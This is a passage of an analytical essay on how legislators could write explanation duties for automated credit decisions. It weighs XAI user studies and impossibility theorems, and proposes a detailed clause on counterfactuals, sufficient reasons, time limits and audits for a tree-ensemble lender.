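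Random words are also easy to recognize as a poor explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test explanations that look sensible but misdescribe the model, which are the kind a dishonest lender would write. *Imperfections of XAI*, a study with 136 participants, found that incorrect explanations affect how much people rely on AI advice and how well they perform with it, so people can't be counted on to disregard them.

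Openness does not reliably win trust for a model that makes visible mistakes, either. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 100 people try a program that estimated the mood of their writing and was typically off by about 16 points out of 100. One version showed only the overall estimate, and the other also coloured each word by its contribution. People expected the second version to perform better but no longer thought so after using it, perhaps because the colours distracted them and conflicted with their simple ideas of how the program worked. After a follow-up study, Springer and Whittaker suggested starting users on simplified feedback that hides potential errors. That may suit a program that estimates mood, but a lender that followed the advice would hide the errors applicants need to see to contest a refusal.

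## Writing an explanation duty that can be met

The GDPR, the AI Act and the American credit laws leave lenders some freedom to choose a guarantee they can compute. A legislator who wanted a stricter duty would need to know which duties are possible. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that some are impossible however fast computers become. According to Rao's theorem, no set of rules can simultaneously allow AI systems unlimited capabilities, require explanations people can understand, and keep the error of those explanations negligible.

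### A proof about length

The proof measures models and explanations by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. A lender's tree ensemble might have 100 trees, each with five levels of yes/no questions about sixty facts. Writing down every question and endpoint takes about 15 kilobytes, so the model's Kolmogorov complexity is at most that size plus a small fixed amount for the program that reads the description.

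If an explanation gave the same answer as the model for every input, the program that computes the explanation would also be a description of the model. An explanation much shorter than the model's shortest description must therefore disagree with the model about at least one input. Rao adds that people can understand explanations only up to some length, while models can grow without limit, so for a large enough model, every explanation that people can understand is wrong about at least one input.

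The argument shows that a short and perfect explanation does not exist. It does not depend on computing time, so it would hold even if P equaled NP. The hardness results for decision trees describe a different obstacle. A single fact may be a sufficient reason for a tree's decision, and the difficulty is finding it.

### How far the theorem reaches

Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and gives an output for every possible input, which makes it a simpler replacement for the model. A letter telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with a steady income doesn't meet this definition, because it predicts nothing about other applicants. Such a letter can be short and exactly true no matter how long the model is.

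Rao also has a theorem that short explanations are enough to explain a model near a single input. The proof works for a small neighbourhood, where the explanation can be that the score stays about the same. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof splits the area into parts but does not count the bits needed to record the model's value in each part.

A replacement that is wrong on some inputs may still be wrong very rarely. Suppose a lender scores applications with a table of points for sixty yes/no features but reverses the table's decision for 10,000 possible applications picked at random. Describing these exceptions takes about 480,000 bits, more than a thousand times as many as the table takes. But the table alone disagrees with the full model on fewer than one in 100 trillion possible applications. Rao's general lower bound on the error is the smallest difference between two distinct outputs.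 This is one wrong answer for a yes/no decision and zero for a score on a continuous scale. The bound does not grow as the explanation gets shorter, although the proof of the impossibility theorem relies on it growing.

Rao does prove a large error for random functions, which assign yes or no to each possible input by coin flip. The theorem is that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false as stated, because an explanation could list the answers for 60 percent of inputs, give the rest whichever answer is more common among them, and be wrong on at most 20 percent of all inputs. The proof does support the claim for explanations up to about 18 percent of the length of the list. But lenders' models are far from random. A random function of sixty yes/no features takes about 144 million gigabytes to write down, while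 the ensemble above takes 15 kilobytes.

Among existing laws, Rao singles out Article 13 of the AI Act as possibly contradictory, on the grounds that it requires systems to be both interpretable and accurate. But the article requires only that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. It does not require a shorter copy of the model or limit an explanation's error. Rao is right to criticize rules that demand "full explainability", but the GDPR, the AI Act and the American credit laws do not demand it.

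A later theorem seems to close one of these gaps. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations of a model's behaviour on a single input. They call such an explanation completely faithful if a program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output. They prove that if good outputs are complex even for someone who knows the input, then either the model performs badly or its completely faithful explanations are long. This result has some force for a chatbot that answers a question with a thousand-word letter, but almost none for a loan decision, where the single word "refused" counts as a completely faithful explanation. The theorem does not cover explanations with small errors or account for limits on computing time, both of which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. They conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations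 are never completely faithful. That assumption is sensible for explanations of a whole system, but not for a tested counterfactual.

Legislators can still use the narrow conclusion that no lender with a complex model can meet a duty to publish a short document that would let anyone predict all the lender's decisions without error.

A limit on an explanation's length can make a duty impossible to meet for single decisions too. Suppose a lender's ensemble consists of sixty trees that each test a different fact about the applicant, and it approves anyone with at least 31 favourable facts. An applicant with no favourable facts asks which ones guaranteed her refusal. Any 30 of them are enough, but no 29 are, since the other 31 could all have been favourable. This is easy to compute, but a duty to state the guarantee in at most four facts would be impossible to meet, even with a faster computer.

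### Advice to legislators

For Artelt and colleagues, whether an explanation must be exact depends on its purpose. They would let firms stop looking for the best explanation when a reasonably good one is enough. If the purpose requires an exact explanation, they accept that firms cannot use every type of model, and they offer their tables of hardness results as a guide for such decisions.

Using the tables that way would exclude too many models. They list finding the closest counterfactual for additive tree models as NP-hard, but *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports that solvers proved counterfactuals were the closest possible for ensembles of 100 trees with five levels. A solver that handles yes/no logic did best when the trees vote, and a program called CPCF did better when they output numerical scores. A regulator should therefore ask for a test on the firm's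 own model before excluding it.

Rao recommends separate requirements for each purpose, and tiers with a smaller permitted error for riskier uses of AI. Tiers alone may not achieve much, because once an explanation is as accurate as its permitted length allows, reducing the error further requires a longer explanation or a simpler model. Rao accepts limits on model complexity for the riskiest uses. Another suggestion, that models with more inputs may need more relaxed standards, would let a lender weaken its duty by adding questions to its form. Rao's alternative, requiring firms with such models to use fewer inputs, avoids that incentive.

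Rao also wants regulators to assess in advance whether a requirement is feasible. They could do this by counting the facts in an explanation and measuring how long a solver takes. They could not use Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can compute it for every model.

In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) studies how explanation requirements have worked in practice and recommends that each requirement specify its audience and goal. An engineer looking for faults, a consumer and an oversight body need different explanations. O'Shaughnessy also warns that detailed rules become outdated because models and explanation methods change faster than law, and suggests technical standards that give regulators a few sets of requirements to choose from. A legislature could put the guarantee in the statute and leave the figures to such a standard.

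Financial supervisors tend to accept more opacity. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, would let banks use complex models that perform better, provided safeguards are in place. It also relays guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors, which sensibly suggests simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. The guidance also suggests that insurers could be allowed to use complex models if they use tools such as Shapley values or LIME. That advice is weaker, because an insurer could run the named tool correctly and still give a customer a list that misidentifies what decided her case. A rule should name the property the explanation must have and let the firm choose the tool.

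### Seven things to settle

Someone drafting a duty can turn this advice into a sequence of decisions.

1. Name the person who receives the explanation and the question it must answer. The American credit law had two aims, according to O'Shaughnessy: to help consumers improve their credit or correct errors, and to discourage discrimination by making creditors give reasons. The first requires changes that an applicant can make. The second requires a test of characteristics that she mostly cannot change.

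2. State the guarantee so that someone could show it to be false. A bill introduced in Idaho in 2019 would have banned tools for assessing defendants before trial unless they were "free from bias". A computer science professor told legislators that definitions of fairness conflict, and others raised political objections. They dropped the ban and passed a requirement to open the tools' documents and data to public inspection.

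3. Say which inputs count as possible. If a reason must hold for every combination of answers that the form accepts, nobody has to build a model of realistic applicants, but the reason may be longer.

4. Set the tolerated error, and say what it is a share of. A lender that may send false letters to 1 percent of applicants has a different duty from one whose every letter may have exceptions among 1 percent of possible applications.

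5. Set two time limits, one for the letter and one for the computation. An applicant can wait thirty days, but a lender with thousands of refusals cannot run a solver for thirty days on each.

6. Say what the lender must send if the computation runs out of time. The fallback should promise less than the original guarantee, but it should still be true.

7. Name who checks, what access they have and who pays. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that requires insurers to explain to the state's insurance regulator how they use outside consumer data. That regulator oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff, and O'Shaughnessy doubts that it could judge from technical explanations whether a practice was unfair.

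### Three clauses for one refusal

Suppose the lender with 100 trees refuses 2,000 applicants a month. Its form has sixty entries, some of them amounts such as income. A legislator might start with this clause:

> The lender must give a refused applicant a clear and meaningful explanation of the main reasons for its decision.

This settles only who receives the explanation. A lender could give the largest negative Shapley values, the closest counterfactual or the facts that guaranteed the refusal, and each could lead to a different letter. An applicant who suspects her letter is wrong would have to argue about what "main" means before anyone could test the letter.

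A legislator who wanted precision might write this instead:

> With every refusal, the lender must immediately state the smallest set of facts that guaranteed it, using no more than four facts.

No such set exists for some refusals, as the ensemble of sixty one-question trees shows. Even without the limit of four, the lender could not be sure of meeting the duty, because finding the smallest set is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues note that this holds even for one tree, so using fewer trees would not remove the problem. The clause also has no fallback, so a lender whose solver runs out of time breaks the law whatever it sends.

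A workable clause is longer:

> 1. Within thirty days of a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant whether changing one or two entries on her form, and nothing else, would have led to approval. If so, it must name such a change, using one entry if one is enough. It must not propose changes to entries that Schedule A lists as beyond an applicant's control.
> 2. If no such change exists, the lender must say so. If its model approves a past applicant who matches her on every entry in Schedule A, it must also name a longer set of changes that would have led to approval, but would not have if any one of them were left out.
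> 3. If she asks, the lender must list entries on her form that guaranteed the refusal, whatever the other entries were. It must have proved that the list is sufficient. It may stop removing unnecessary entries after five minutes of computing, but must then tell her that the list may be longer than necessary.
> 4. If she asks, the lender must say whether changing only characteristics in Schedule B, which it may not lawfully use, would have led to approval.
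> 5. Every statement must be true of the model that made the decision. Each year an independent auditor, paid by the lender and given access to that model, must test 299 letters picked at random. If the lender reaches the five-minute limit on more than 1 percent of the lists under paragraph 3, it must change its method or its model.

Finding the fewest changes is NP-hard in general, but paragraph 1 requires it only up to a limit of two. Each question in a tree compares one entry with one threshold, and 100 trees with five levels contain at most 3,100 questions. Changing an income has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, so a program needs to try at most 3,100 single changes and about 4.8 million pairs. At 100,000 model runs a second, that takes less than 50 seconds per applicant, or about 27 hours of computing for a month's refusals. A limit of three could mean five billion combinations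 and almost fourteen hours for one applicant, so a higher limit would depend on solvers. Two will be enough for many people, since the median in the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues was one.

Complying with paragraph 2 takes even less computation. The lender starts with the approved applicant's answers and tries to undo the differences one at a time, starting again after each success, until it can undo no more. With sixty entries, this takes at most 1,830 runs.

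The fallback in paragraph 3 needs no extra computation with the deletion algorithm, because the entries still fixed are sufficient at every step. If the algorithm stops early, the list of those entries is a true reason that may contain unnecessary entries. If checking one entry takes too long, the program can keep that entry and move on.

A five-minute limit seems generous. Ignatiev and colleagues ran 3,755 searches for a subset-minimal reason on tree ensembles, and none took that long. If those cases were typical, the true timeout rate would very probably be below 0.1 percent. However, their ensembles had 50 trees per class and this lender's model has 100 trees, so a ceiling of 1 percent allows for a higher rate.

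Without that ceiling, a lender could choose a poor solver and return each applicant's whole form as the explanation. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) shows how much the choice of solver can matter. It compared two programs on ensembles of 100 trees with up to six levels, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. On one task for XGBoost models, the existing program PyXAI found an explanation every time, while the paper's own method found one in 20.8 percent of cases.

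Another useful fallback is to find a *tree-specific* reason. To check a list of facts, a program looks at each tree separately and finds the most favourable endpoint that those facts allow. If the sum of these best results is too low for approval, the facts guarantee the refusal. The best endpoints of two trees may require contradictory answers, so the method can keep unnecessary facts, but it never gives a false reason. For this lender, each check covers at most 3,200 endpoints.

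Paragraph 4 serves the second aim of the American law. If Schedule B lists three yes/no characteristics, the lender has seven combinations to test. A lender that might have to admit in writing that nationality decided a case has a strong incentive to check for this before it installs the model. But paragraph 4 does not cover stand-ins for the listed characteristics, such as an address, and a model that never receives an applicant's nationality will always pass.

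The audit in paragraph 5 is also feasible, since repeating the search under paragraph 1 for 299 letters takes about four hours. If all of them pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the year's letters are false.

The longer clause counts entries but ignores how hard each one is to change and how one change affects another, so some advice will be impractical. It would be sensible to keep the vague clause as a general duty and add the longer, precise one as a minimum, so that a court could still object to advice that was correct but useless.

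### Whether hardness becomes an excuse

Consumer advocates have reason to be wary of any rule with a fallback. Once the law accepts that some explanations are too hard to compute, a lender can install the most complicated model available and claim it could do no better, even though it chose the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union does not accept complexity as an excuse for not meeting the GDPR duty, and the American regulator took a similar view in guidance it has since withdrawn.

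This reply is right about firms that knew the rule when they chose their model. Whether an explanation is hard to compute depends on the guarantee and the model. The legislator picks the guarantee, so hardness is a legitimate argument against a proposed guarantee while the rule is a draft. Once the rule is set, a firm can test its explanation program on a thousand past refusals before it puts a model into use, and see how often the program fails. A firm that uses the model despite the failures should bear the consequences, as the 1 percent ceiling ensures. The reply is less fair to a firm whose model was in use before the rule existed, which is a reason for a transition period but not for a permanent exemption.

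Strict explanation duties can also exclude models that make better decisions. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, notes that strict explainability rules effectively prohibit the most advanced models and deprive banks of potentially better risk management. The best evidence on lending comes from *Unpacking the Black Box* by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), who analyse a regulator that can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. They show that restricting lenders to models simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient if the best model is complex enough and the lender's aims do not differ too much from the regulator's. In their data on consumer loans, complex models served both the lender and the regulator better than simple transparent ones when the regulator used tools aimed at a specific concern, such as racial disparities.

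That finding weakens Rudin's case for readable models, at least in lending. It also supports asking precise questions, because Blattner and colleagues find that tools designed to describe a model's average behaviour are generally inefficient. But they judge the models by what lenders and regulators want. A refused applicant has a separate interest in learning why she was refused, which greater accuracy for everyone else does not satisfy.

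A legislator can use the firm's figures to weigh a model's extra accuracy against the loss in its explanations. Suppose a lender's records show that its ensemble decides 100 more applications in 10,000 correctly than the best readable model does. If the lender refuses 2,000 of those 10,000 people, all of them ask for a list, and the computation runs out of time for 1 percent of the lists, 20 people get a true reason that may be longer than necessary. Sparing them that would not justify barring the ensemble and making 100 more wrong decisions. The loss is much greater with a large language model that reads applicants' letters, because the lender could not give anyone a useful list that it could prove correct.

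Rao's tiers are useful here, with the guarantee varying by tier as well as the tolerated error. For a €10 phone contract like CK's, paragraphs 1 and 2 might be enough, and a company could meet them with almost any model that gives the same answer each time. For a mortgage, a legislator could also require paragraph 3, which would keep large language models out of the decision until someone found a way to prove the required reasons for them.
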